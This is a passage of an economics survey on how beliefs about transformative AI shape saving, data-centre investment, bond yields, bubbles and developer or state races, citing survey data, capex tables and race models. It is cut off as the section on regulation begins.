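There is still little direct evidence on how households respond to AI. The best comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of a rotating panel of about 1,300 American household heads. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) analyses workers' answers from December 2024 and December 2025. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%.

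Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than other workers, after accounting for factors such as income, age and past saving. That is the opposite of both ordinary precautionary saving and what Maresca's model predicts for someone who expects to lose her wages to AI.

But it isn't good evidence for Chow and colleagues' theory either. In that theory, people save less because they expect to be richer or dead, whereas these workers were afraid of becoming poorer. They may simply have been short of money already. In 2025, 35% of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could afford as much. When Chapleau and colleagues account for this, the estimated effect of worrying about AI gets slightly smaller and less precise.

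The survey also counts how many people expected to save a smaller share but doesn't measure how much less they planned to save. Chapleau and colleagues define the saving rate as the share of income that people plan to save "rather than invest or spend". If workers understood the question that way, someone who moved her monthly savings from a bank account into AI shares would count as saving less, even though she did what Maresca's model predicts.

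Workers with higher incomes were less likely to expect their saving rate to fall. Wealthy households own most of the capital and have the most to gain at high values of $\lambda$, so total saving could rise even if most families saved less.

An experiment unrelated to AI suggests that households may not all change their saving in the same direction. In *Polarizing Time Preferences*, Fofana (2026) made 2,000 people's future income seem more uncertain. Some households saved more and others saved less, so total saving changed little.

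In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi surveyed workers in Luxembourg and found that their views of the risks from new technology differed considerably by socio-economic background. The households in Maresca's model, however, all share the same forecast.

Many people may have no firm expectations to act on. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, note that people are often inattentive and that their reported economic expectations are fragile and only weakly linked to their decisions. They seem unlikely to have thought harder about when TAI will arrive than about next year's inflation. Interest rates could still respond if professional investors were paying attention, as Chow and colleagues point out, but most families would then react to the rates and not to TAI.

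Worrying about losing a job next year is also very different from expecting AI to do all work by 2040. A better experiment would randomly assign people different timelines and different accounts of who will own the AI, then track what they did with their money over the following year, including what they invested in. If Maresca is right, an earlier date should make people save more when they think AI income will go to the wealthy, and less when they think everyone will get an equal share.

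## Investor beliefs and the AI investment boom

Whatever households do with their savings, a few companies decide how many data centres to build. Outsiders can measure this part of the loop better than any other, because listed companies have to report what they spend. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) of the five largest American spenders, in billions of dollars:

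| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The 2026 forecasts date from June and are already too low. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*). Those two changes alone bring the total to about $795 billion. No company has published a plan for 2027, so the last column is an estimate based mostly on contracts, leases and revenue targets the companies have disclosed.

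Some of this money pays for warehouses and offices, and some goes abroad. Still, the June forecast for 2026 equals about 2.4% of American output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

### Who pays

All five companies have large businesses outside AI whose earnings can pay for part of their AI investment. They are also making commitments that don't yet appear in their capital expenditure. As of March 2026, Microsoft had signed $197 billion of leases that had not started, up from $93 billion nine months earlier. Oracle, the smallest of the five, announced a $50 billion financing programme in February, more than twice its capital expenditure in the 2025 financial year. Some of Oracle's customers pay for chips in advance or supply their own.

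Some of the money also depends on investors' confidence in the AI laboratories. Amazon's estimate for 2027 rests partly on agreements to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with several gigawatts of computing capacity. If outside investors stopped funding the laboratories, Amazon could be left with data centres built for customers who can't pay. A loss of confidence among those investors could therefore reduce spending even by companies that don't need their money.

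### Working back from spending to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even. In their model, the AI sector occasionally has a boom, a sudden jump in productivity, after which companies want proportionately more capital. They treat the spending from 2024 to 2027 as the response to one boom that had already happened.

The arithmetic starts from the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022. If a quarter of AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and companies were only replacing it, they owned $620 billion of it. Suppose the boom makes them want $m$ times as much. In the first year they replace $155 billion of old capital and add $620(m-1)$ billion of new capital. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion in the table gives

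$$620\,(1.75m-0.75)=2{,}452, \qquad m\approx 2.7$$

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter stressed that the jump applies to AI capital, not to the whole economy. She added that these companies' earnings would have to rise by roughly the same factor to justify the investment. That would be unusual for so many large companies at once, but she doesn't think it is impossible.

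For the years after 2027, the model adds two chances of another boom of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a probability of 50%. The spending data don't imply that figure. Wachter and her brother chose it because a coin flip is the most uncertain bet there is. This gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
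| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the "singularity" adds only about 7% a year to growth on average from 2024 to 2030. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is far below the 30% a year that both Maresca and Chow and colleagues use to define TAI. Companies could therefore be right to spend this much even if TAI doesn't arrive by 2030.

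The method can't show whether companies are right, though. They may be too optimistic, or each may be building for a market that only one of them can win. A listener on the call suggested that companies may also expect the government to rescue them if the investment fails, so they would invest even if they expected a smaller jump in productivity. Wachter replied that the model leaves this out.

A more important problem for timelines is that companies may be investing for a boom they expect rather than one that has already happened. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this would lower their estimate. Under their equations, if companies already saw a 50% chance of another boom next year, the same spending would imply a jump of about 1.9 times instead of 2.7. Spending data can't separate belief in present productivity from belief in future breakthroughs, and only the second concerns when transformative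 AI will arrive.

### How much a belief is worth in investment

In this model, beliefs affect investment, but nothing companies do changes the chance or date of a boom. The model still gives a rough measure of how strongly beliefs affect investment, for which the toy model used an invented elasticity of 0.75.

Let $p$ be the chance of a boom next year and $J$ the factor by which it would multiply productivity. The amount of capital companies want is then proportional to

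$$\left(1-p+p\,J^{2/3}\right)^{1.5}$$

The table shows how much more capital companies want, according to this formula, when $p$ rises by 1% of its value. The last column is that result times 0.4, the toy model's elasticity of the arrival probability with respect to investment.

| Chance of a boom each year | Jump in productivity | Extra capital wanted for a 1% rise in that chance | Feedback strength |
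|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.7 times | 0.05% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 0.48% | 0.19 |
| 4% | 20 times | 0.30% | 0.12 |

The feedback is weak in every row. When a boom is unlikely, companies gain little by preparing for it, especially since a quarter of what they build will be obsolete within a year. They respond more if they expect a bigger jump, so belief in transformative AI should raise investment more than belief in an ordinary improvement.

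These figures describe the response after companies have adjusted. While companies are still adjusting, spending can change much more. When the chance of a boom rises from about zero to 50% in the model, spending in 2028 reaches $1.7 trillion, four times what companies need to replace old equipment. The formula also leaves out fear of falling behind a rival and the possibility that investors get carried away.

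### What bond markets do when AI improves

Belief in TAI could also change investment through borrowing costs, which should rise sharply according to Chow and colleagues' saving formula. Wachter and Wachter predict a much smaller rise. In the long run of their model, AI makes up nearly the whole economy and growth averages about 7% a year, yet the risk-free interest rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%. The rise is small because growth comes in rare jumps that may not happen, and cautious people save in case they don't. Its size depends on how cautious people are. With a risk aversion of 1 instead of 3, the rate would rise by almost two percentage points, and with 6 it would rise by less than a tenth of a point. Wachter and Wachter say their simplified calculation understates the full effect. Even so, it suggests investors could expect a lot from AI without bond yields looking very unusual.

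Long-term yields actually seem to fall in response to AI news. In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi extended their study to 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They again found that long-term yields fell. The average drop was around a tenth of a percentage point and lasted about six weeks.

They then checked whether Metaculus's forecast date for general AI had moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but did not change by a statistically reliable amount around the other 13. This makes it more likely that investors were responding to the pace of AI progress, but it also makes the fall in yields even harder to reconcile with the simple saving models. If slower expected growth fully explained the fall, their simplified model implies that the average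 release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. If releases had no effect, movements this large would appear about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% in a window of 30. The result also holds after leaving out any single release date, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

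*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. It adds the main releases of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the closed releases but rose by about as much around the open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved similarly around both kinds of release. If bond buyers were reacting only to AGI's expected arrival date, open and closed releases should have moved yields in the same direction.

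Björkegren suggests that investors may care who will receive the gains from AI. A closed model concentrates those gains in one company, while an open one lets many companies share them. The sample is still small, so the release dates may also have happened to coincide with other news.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers an explanation based on government finances rather than saving. Faster growth would improve those finances, so good news about AI makes government bonds safer and lowers their yields. However, Andrews and Farboodi find that the cost of insuring against a US government default mostly didn't change around the releases. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell when forecasts moved earlier, which government finances alone don't obviously explain.

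The fall in corporate yields means that progress in AI may make further progress slightly cheaper to finance. The effect of any single release is tiny. A company that borrows $100 billion saves $100 million a year if its interest rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point. There is also little sign that releases make it easier to raise money by selling shares, since Nvidia's share price showed no consistent response.

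### How a bubble could leave something behind

*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2025) describes a much stronger loop, in which investors are wrong about AI's returns but permanently change the economy by acting on their mistake.

In his model, people own conventional capital, such as machines and buildings, and can also own AI capital, which does workers' tasks. Normally, each extra machine earns less than the last because there are too few workers to use it. Companies can avoid this by adding AI capital along with machines, so the return on capital stops falling until they reach a limit on how much AI they can deploy.

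As AI does more of the work, a larger share of income goes to the people who own it. Workers in the model own nothing and spend all their wages. Owners save, and they value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it will buy. In an economy that has settled down, the return they require is

$$R=\frac{d}{1+\omega W}$$

where $d$ is the rate at which they discount the future, $W$ is their wealth and $\omega$ measures how much they value being wealthy. (Caballero uses other letters.) Richer owners are content with a lower return. AI therefore makes capital cheaper to fund by making its owners richer, and cheaper funding can support more capital.

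This allows the same economy to settle at two different levels. At the low level, owners are not rich enough to accept the returns that AI capital would earn, so nobody deploys any. At the high level, they are. Between the two lies a threshold. An economy just below it tends to slide back to the low level, and one just above it can keep growing to the high level. The parameters behind Caballero's graphs give these values:

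| | Low level | Threshold | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (low level = 100) | 100 | 111 | 131 |
| Return owners require | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 65% | 62% |
| Wages (low level = 100) | 100 | 101 | 103 |

Caballero chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, not to match the real economy, so the numbers are not forecasts. In the model, wages rise slightly even though workers' share of income falls, because workers end up with more conventional capital to work with.

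### Why correct prices cannot start the boom

If the high level can sustain itself, investors might seem able to reach it by agreeing to expect it. They would bid up the price of capital, companies would build more, and the economy would cross the threshold.

In Caballero's model, that plan fails because investors will pay a high price for capital only if they earn the return they require every year. Until the economy crosses the threshold, capital earns less than that, so its price would have to keep rising to make up the difference. But a rising price leads companies to invest more, which leaves owners less and less to consume, until they would eventually have nothing. Investors who foresaw this wouldn't pay the high price, so the only price consistent with correct beliefs keeps the economy at the low level.

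In the earlier example, investors could correctly believe in an arrival probability of either 4% or 12%, so a shared change of mind was enough to move them from one to the other. In this case, investors who start at the low level have to make a mistake to leave it.

The result depends on a condition about where the path of correct prices to the high level begins, so it isn't a general law of investment booms. Caballero checks by computer that the condition holds for his illustrative parameters but doesn't prove it for all others. In a 2006 model he built with Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour, correct expectations could take an economy from the low level to the high one.

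### A race between building and doubt

Suppose investors come to believe, wrongly, that capital will keep earning an extra return of $x$ percentage points a year. They bid up its price, and companies build more. The extra return never appears, so investors gradually lose faith. If they update their estimate in a standard statistical way, but at each moment price capital as if the current estimate will last for ever, the belief after $t$ years is

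$$x_t=\frac{x_0}{1+h_0t}$$

Here $x_0$ is the initial belief and $h_0$ is the initial speed of learning (unrelated to the arrival probability $h$ in the toy model). The belief falls to half its initial value after $1/h_0$ years and never reaches zero.

Investors need a minimum level of belief to keep the boom going. With Caballero's parameters, this minimum starts at about 0.29 percentage points. It begins to fall once the capital stock has grown by 3.5%, when companies start to deploy AI, and reaches zero at the threshold, when the stock has grown by 11%. The boom succeeds if investors' belief stays above the minimum until the threshold is reached.

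The full model calculates the price of capital at every moment, but a simpler version can show how the race works. It assumes that each percentage point of mistaken belief raises the price of capital 3% above normal. Under Caballero's investment equation, the capital stock then grows by 1.2% a year for each point.

If investors start with a belief of one point and a learning speed of 0.05, they take 20 years to lose half their optimism. After five years, the belief has fallen to 0.8 points and the stock has grown by 5.5%. After about 11 years, the belief is 0.64 points and the stock crosses the threshold, after which investors can lose the rest of their optimism without undoing the boom.

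| Initial belief | Time for belief to halve | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 years | Crosses the threshold after about 11 years |
| 1 point | 2 years | Collapses after about 5 years, with capital up 3% |
| 2 points | 2 years | Crosses the threshold after about 17 years |

In the second row, investors begin as hopeful as in the first but learn too quickly. When their belief falls below the minimum, the price of capital drops at once, companies no longer replace all the capital that wears out, and the capital stock shrinks back to its starting level. The price also falls after a successful boom, but gradually, and the capital remains. A fall in AI share prices would therefore not by itself show that the boom had failed.

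In Caballero's model, anything that temporarily raises the return investors expect would help push the economy across the threshold, just as mistaken optimism does. A government could presumably subsidize investment and withdraw the subsidy once the economy had crossed. The subsidy could raise expected returns by less than a bubble does, because optimism has to start well above the minimum if it is to last through years of disappointment.

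The model predicts that interest rates rise during the boom and fall only once the capital is in place, which fits poorly with the bond evidence. Andrews and Farboodi find that when releases brought AGI forecasts forward, yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at short maturities, which cover the years when a boom should push rates up. Long-term yields could fall because investors expect to reach the high level eventually, but that doesn't explain why short-term yields fell.

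The AI in Caballero's model already exists and never improves, and people only have to build enough of it, so the threshold also isn't an arrival date for TAI. The 11 years in the example are the time needed to accumulate capital, and investment never leads to a new invention. Using the model to study timelines would require adding a link from AI capital to research. That link might strengthen the feedback, since some of the money spent in a failed boom would still have paid for discoveries.

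### Expectations that prove themselves right

In two older models, investors can change what happens without making a mistake.

Andrei Shleifer's *Implementation Cycles* (1986) distinguishes inventing a product from launching it. Inventions arrive steadily in different industries, but each company can choose when to launch its own. Since competitors soon copy a new product, the inventor earns high profits only briefly and wants to launch during a boom, when customers have money to spend. If every company expects a boom in three years, they may all hold back their inventions until then. Launching them together raises incomes and causes the boom they expected. If companies had all expected a different date, the boom could have happened then instead.

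Applied to AI, this would change when the economy is transformed but not when anything is invented. Companies might have systems that could do most office work but delay the costly reorganisation needed to use them until they expected other companies to reorganise too. This would delay TAI if it is defined by growth, but not if it is defined by what AI can do. However, an AI company that expects a rival to release a similar model next month has a strong reason not to wait.

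*Stagnation Traps* (2018), by Gianluca Benigno and Luca Fornaro, is closer to an endogenous timeline because in its model expectations affect research itself. People who expect slow growth expect lower incomes, so they spend less. The central bank cuts interest rates to revive spending, but it can't cut them much below zero, so spending stays low. Low sales make innovation less profitable, so companies do less of it and growth is slow, as people expected. If people expected faster growth, the same economy could have full employment and grow faster.

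A government could in principle end such a trap by convincing people that growth will recover, for example with a believable promise to subsidise innovation, because the hopeful belief would also be correct. In Caballero's model, by contrast, convincing people of the truth would end the boom. It is hard to tell which case is closer to the present, because investors would be building data centres now whether they were right about AI or temporarily wrong.

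Neither older model was about AI, and a stagnation trap requires weak demand across the whole economy. A few technology companies can keep spending heavily on research even when everyone else is pessimistic. Pessimism would probably matter more for AI if it spread to the investors who fund the AI labs.

### After a crash

The effect of a crash on the arrival date depends on how much spending falls and how long the existing equipment stays useful. With the spending figures and 25% depreciation rate from Wachter and Wachter, the five companies' capital would be about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2026. The table shows what would happen to that capital if their spending then stayed at a constant level.

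| Yearly spending from 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 | Stock at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $755 billion (2026 level) | $1.8 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| $381 billion (2025 level) | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $155 billion (2022 level) | $1.2 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

Spending could halve without the stock of chips shrinking. Total computing power would keep growing for a while, because the replacement chips would be better than the old ones. A crash of that size would be milder than the complete halt in compute growth from 2027 that delays the Automated Coder by nine years, but growth would still be much slower than in recent years.

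People often compare the AI boom to the laying of too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that all of those cables are in use today. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because cable is still usable after ten years in the ground, while most AI chips will be out of date in about four. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips. Better algorithms would probably be the most durable legacy because they don't wear out, although some unpublished ones might be lost if a laboratory went bankrupt.

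A crash would also change who could use the equipment. Chips would become cheaper to rent, which would help university researchers and any laboratory that still had cash. Laboratories that depended on new investment might have to lay off researchers just as compute became cheap. The established technology companies could keep operating on their other earnings, so AI research might become more concentrated even as it slowed.

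Caballero's model probably understates the harm of a failed boom. In the model, capital returns to its old level and wages never fall below where they began, because it has no unemployment and no banks that could fail. In reality, investors who had lost a lot of money might refuse to fund AI for years, even if the technology kept improving.

A crash would clearly delay TAI compared with a continued boom, but a boom followed by a crash would probably still bring TAI sooner than no boom at all, unless the losses turned investors or governments against AI for a long time. If spending fell back to its 2022 level in 2027, the five companies would still have about 40% more capital at the end of 2030 than if they had never raised spending above that level. They would also have everything that researchers learned during the boom.

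## Rivalry between developers and between states

A company that thinks TAI is thirty years away may still hurry if it fears that a rival could build it in ten. The rival, seeing this, then has the same reason to speed up. These fears can make TAI arrive sooner even if they are wrong, because two sides that overestimate each other may both work faster than they otherwise would.

A strong rival can also reduce investment in AI, if a company decides that it can't win and spends its money on something else. Households competing for wealth face a similar choice, but unlike a household, a large developer or a state can by itself change when transformative AI arrives.

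### Paying up front or as the race goes on

In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms compete for a prize that goes only to the first to succeed. Each firm makes a single payment $x$ at the start, which buys it a constant chance $h$ of success per year. If its rivals' combined chance is $a$, the prize is worth $V$ to the winner and firms discount the future at rate $d$, a firm's expected profit is

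$$\frac{Vh}{a+h+d}-x$$

More rivals reduce the gain a firm can expect from its spending but not the cost, so each firm spends less. The invention still arrives sooner on average, because the extra firms more than make up for the lower spending by each one.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption. Their firms also pay $x$ every year until someone succeeds. Leaving out any fixed cost, expected profit becomes

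$$\frac{Vh-x}{a+h+d}$$

A rival still lowers a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens how long the firm has to pay and removes a reason to go slowly. A firm with no rivals can take its time and still collect the whole prize, but a firm with several has to expect that someone else will take it. Each firm therefore tries harder when it has more rivals.

This comparison of the two models assumes that a firm's chance of success grows with the square root of its spending and that the discount rate is 1.5%. The prize in each model is set so that two firms would each choose a 5% chance of success per year. The average wait in years is one divided by the sum of the firms' annual chances.

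| Firms | Each firm's chance per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5% | 10 years |
| Four, if effort didn't change | 5% | 5 years |
| Four, paying up front (Loury) | 4.2% | 5.9 years |
| Four, paying as they go (Lee and Wilde) | 6% | 4.2 years |

Most of the change comes from having more firms rather than from how each firm reacts to the others. A firm's beliefs about its rival also have a fairly small effect. If one of two firms wrongly concludes that its rival's annual chance of success has doubled to 10%, it raises its own from 5% to about 5.6% when it pays as it goes, and lowers it to about 4.5% when it pays up front. In the toy loop, this reaction would add about 0.17 to the feedback strength with pay-as-you-go costs and subtract about 0.05 with upfront costs. Doubling the prize has a much larger effect. With pay-as-you-go costs, both firms then choose about 9.7%, and the average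 wait falls from 10 years to just over 5.

AI development has costs of both kinds. Salaries, electricity and rented chips look like Lee and Wilde's yearly payments, and so does a chip that will be obsolete in four years. A signed long-term lease on a data centre looks more like Loury's single payment. But a company that loses the race can still use the data centre to serve customers, so it risks less by paying up front than Loury's firms do.

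The more serious problem, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, is that past research in both models has no effect on a firm's present chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead. Some older models assume the opposite extreme, in which even a tiny lead makes everyone else give up. AI companies do build on their own past work, but their rivals have kept going. If one company took a lead that the others thought decisive, its rivals might stop spending, and the leader could then slow down without being overtaken.

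### Cutting precautions to finish first

Developers can also gain time by doing less safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

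A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and $1-e$ if another team does, where $e$ is the teams' "enmity". Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ losing is as bad as a disaster.

How much safety the teams give up depends on what they know. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all $n$ teams choose a safety level of $\mu/(en)$, up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by $e$. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it takes only 30% of full precautions, which is just little enough that the second team would rather lose than cut further. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when $\mu=2$:

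| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all raise the danger here, except that more teams can sometimes reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

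The model does not include the date when transformative AI arrives, but if safety work takes time, teams that skip it finish sooner. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams cut safety by the same amount. This raises the risk of disaster without improving any team's chance of winning, and it would also bring the arrival date forward.

### Two states and a shared disaster

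Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states deciding when to deploy AGI, which he assumes would give the first to deploy it a decisive advantage. Deployment costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ the AGI is safe and worth $V$, of which the second state gets a share $S$. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state $D$. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

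$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

A state wants to deploy first once $L$ is greater than $F$. The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the race ends when the value of AGI reaches

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

The size of the catastrophe has no effect on this threshold. It does affect the value at which deployment would be worthwhile for a state that had no rival to worry about, and the still higher value that would satisfy a planner who counted both states' losses. For example, suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the winner takes everything:

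| Who decides | Deploys at this value if a catastrophe costs each state $10 trillion | If it costs each state $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Racing states | $1.25 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| One state, counting only its own losses | $3.75 trillion | $6.25 trillion |
| Planner, counting both states' losses | $6.25 trillion | $11.25 trillion |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. His thresholds are levels of AGI's value, so converting them to dates requires an assumption about how fast that value grows. If it doubled every year and AGI's safety stayed the same, the racing states in the first column would deploy about 2.3 years before the planner would. If AGI were worth twice as much at every date, they would deploy a year earlier.

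The cancellation is less general than it looks, because it compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. In the suicide region, deploying has a negative expected payoff, so a state that was sure its rival would hold back would do better to hold back too. This restraint is fragile if the value of AGI keeps rising, because deploying first will eventually be worthwhile. If one state plans to deploy at that point, the other has a reason to deploy just before it, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. Each state therefore has to trust that the other will wait now and will still be waiting when AGI is worth more.

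The catastrophe also no longer cancels out if each state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive to go first a "saviour premium", equal to $D$ times the difference in safety. In the example, a state that thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% has a premium of $1 trillion. This covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy if AGI had any positive value. Both states can believe that their own AGI is safer, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe then gives each of them more reason to hurry.

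### Watching a rival

Better information about a rival can speed up a race or slow it down. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), firms that learn more about earlier competitors' investments spend more on research in total. Tan expects monitoring to slow a race while both states are far from AGI and to trigger a sprint near the end, when the slower state sees that it is about to lose.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a different kind of information, namely whether a rival has stopped. Two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the annual risk of disaster equals the percentage by which another year of development would raise its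 profits if its rival had stopped. For example, if another year would add 10%, both firms stop by the time the risk reaches 10% a year.

This works because a firm that stops knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If the rival would find out too slowly, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain. Such delays could occur in AI because companies use systems internally before outsiders know about them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a delay in its own model of a race.

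Trust between firms matters as well as how quickly they detect a stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that the other will never stop. In a version where both firms would like to stop immediately if the other did, low trust always leads to disaster, while high trust makes it very unlikely that two such firms will race forever. With moderate trust either can happen, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

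The same inspections could reveal that a rival is close, which gives a developer a reason to hurry, or that the rival has stopped, which gives the developer a chance to stop too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, TAI might never arrive if the firms stop early enough, so rivalry can determine whether it arrives as well as when.

### What developers and governments say

Industry leaders have described their situation in much the same way. According to Fudenberg and Koh, an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites Amodei among its sources for the familiar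 objection that a laboratory that slows down may lose its commercial lead.

Others justify speed by what a rival would do with AGI. According to Tan, Sam Altman of OpenAI presents American-led, democratic AGI as the only protection against authoritarian alternatives. Amodei, he says, argues that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk founded xAI to correct his competitors' mistakes. These are Tan's paraphrases, but they fit the saviour premium well. The White House also presented AI as a race when it called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

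Such statements are weak evidence of what anyone would do. A company risks nothing by saying it would stop if everyone else did while everyone else continues, and one that wanted to race for profit would also benefit from blaming its rivals. But the statements do show that leaders of competing companies publicly accept the premise of the coordination models, that they would rather slow down together than race. We will find out whether they mean it only if one of them can see the others slowing down.

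### How much speed the contest adds

Gan uses a model to estimate how rivalry affects the period from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a single rule set the share of compute that all three could spend on capability research, at the level that gave them the best joint outcome, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

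The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then asks what would make laboratories go that fast. At the assumed speed, another month of delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Laboratories are impatient, and each bears only part of the risk it creates, but these factors alone would lead them to refuse the extra month only if it reduced the risk by less than about a tenth as much. Gan attributes the rest to rivalry and sets its strength in the model to match the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce a race that fast, but not whether rivalry is that strong.

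Extending the period to 69 months would also require nearly halting capability research. Halving research's share of compute, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22, because the total stock of compute doubles every six months. By the same formula, reaching 69 months would mean using only about 0.06% of compute for capability research. A laboratory that made this cut alone would cause much less delay than a common rule would, since its rivals would slow down only partly.

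### Whether the premises fit AI

All these races depend on a large reward for coming first. So far, the AI market hasn't offered one that large, since no company's new model has put the other leading companies out of business. AGI might be different if it let its owner improve it faster than rivals could follow. That depends largely on whether AI research can speed itself up enough to keep accelerating, and Cunningham and colleagues judge that it can't yet. Even if they are right, leaders who believe that whoever builds AGI first will win everything will still race to build it.

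If followers can catch up easily, they lose less by coming second. In the example from Tan's model, giving the second state a quarter of the prize doubles the value at which the race ends, from $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion. At a share of 40%, racing states would wait as long as the planner. In Gan's extreme case, every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead and all three slow to the pace of the common rule. Real laboratories publish late and keep a lot secret, and Gan notes that published findings also reach foreign rivals. A government racing against such a rival would probably see easy imitation as a reason for secrecy, which would restore the reward for being first.

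The classic race models also assume that one firm's spending doesn't make research harder for another, but AI companies compete for the same chips and power. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and each has a 5% chance of success a year, and one outbids its rival for a fifth of the rival's chips. If the elasticity of the chance of success with respect to chips is 0.4, the buyer's chance rises to about 5.4% and the rival's falls to about 4.6%. The average wait until one of them succeeds goes from 10 years to 10.05, so the purchase makes the buyer more likely to win but delays the expected date by less than three weeks.

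The effect would be different if TAI needed a single training run too large for either company's original stock of chips. Collecting the chips in one place could then make TAI arrive sooner, and splitting them among more rivals could delay it. Rival states that buy from separate chip industries don't face the same limit, because one can expand without taking chips from the other.

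## Regulation as a response to the expected date

Two governments that expect TAI at the same early date could respond in opposite ways. One might try to slow it down with licences, limits on computing power or a pause, because it wants more time to prepare. The other might try to speed it up with subsidies, fast building permits or a state project, because it fears that another country will develop it first.

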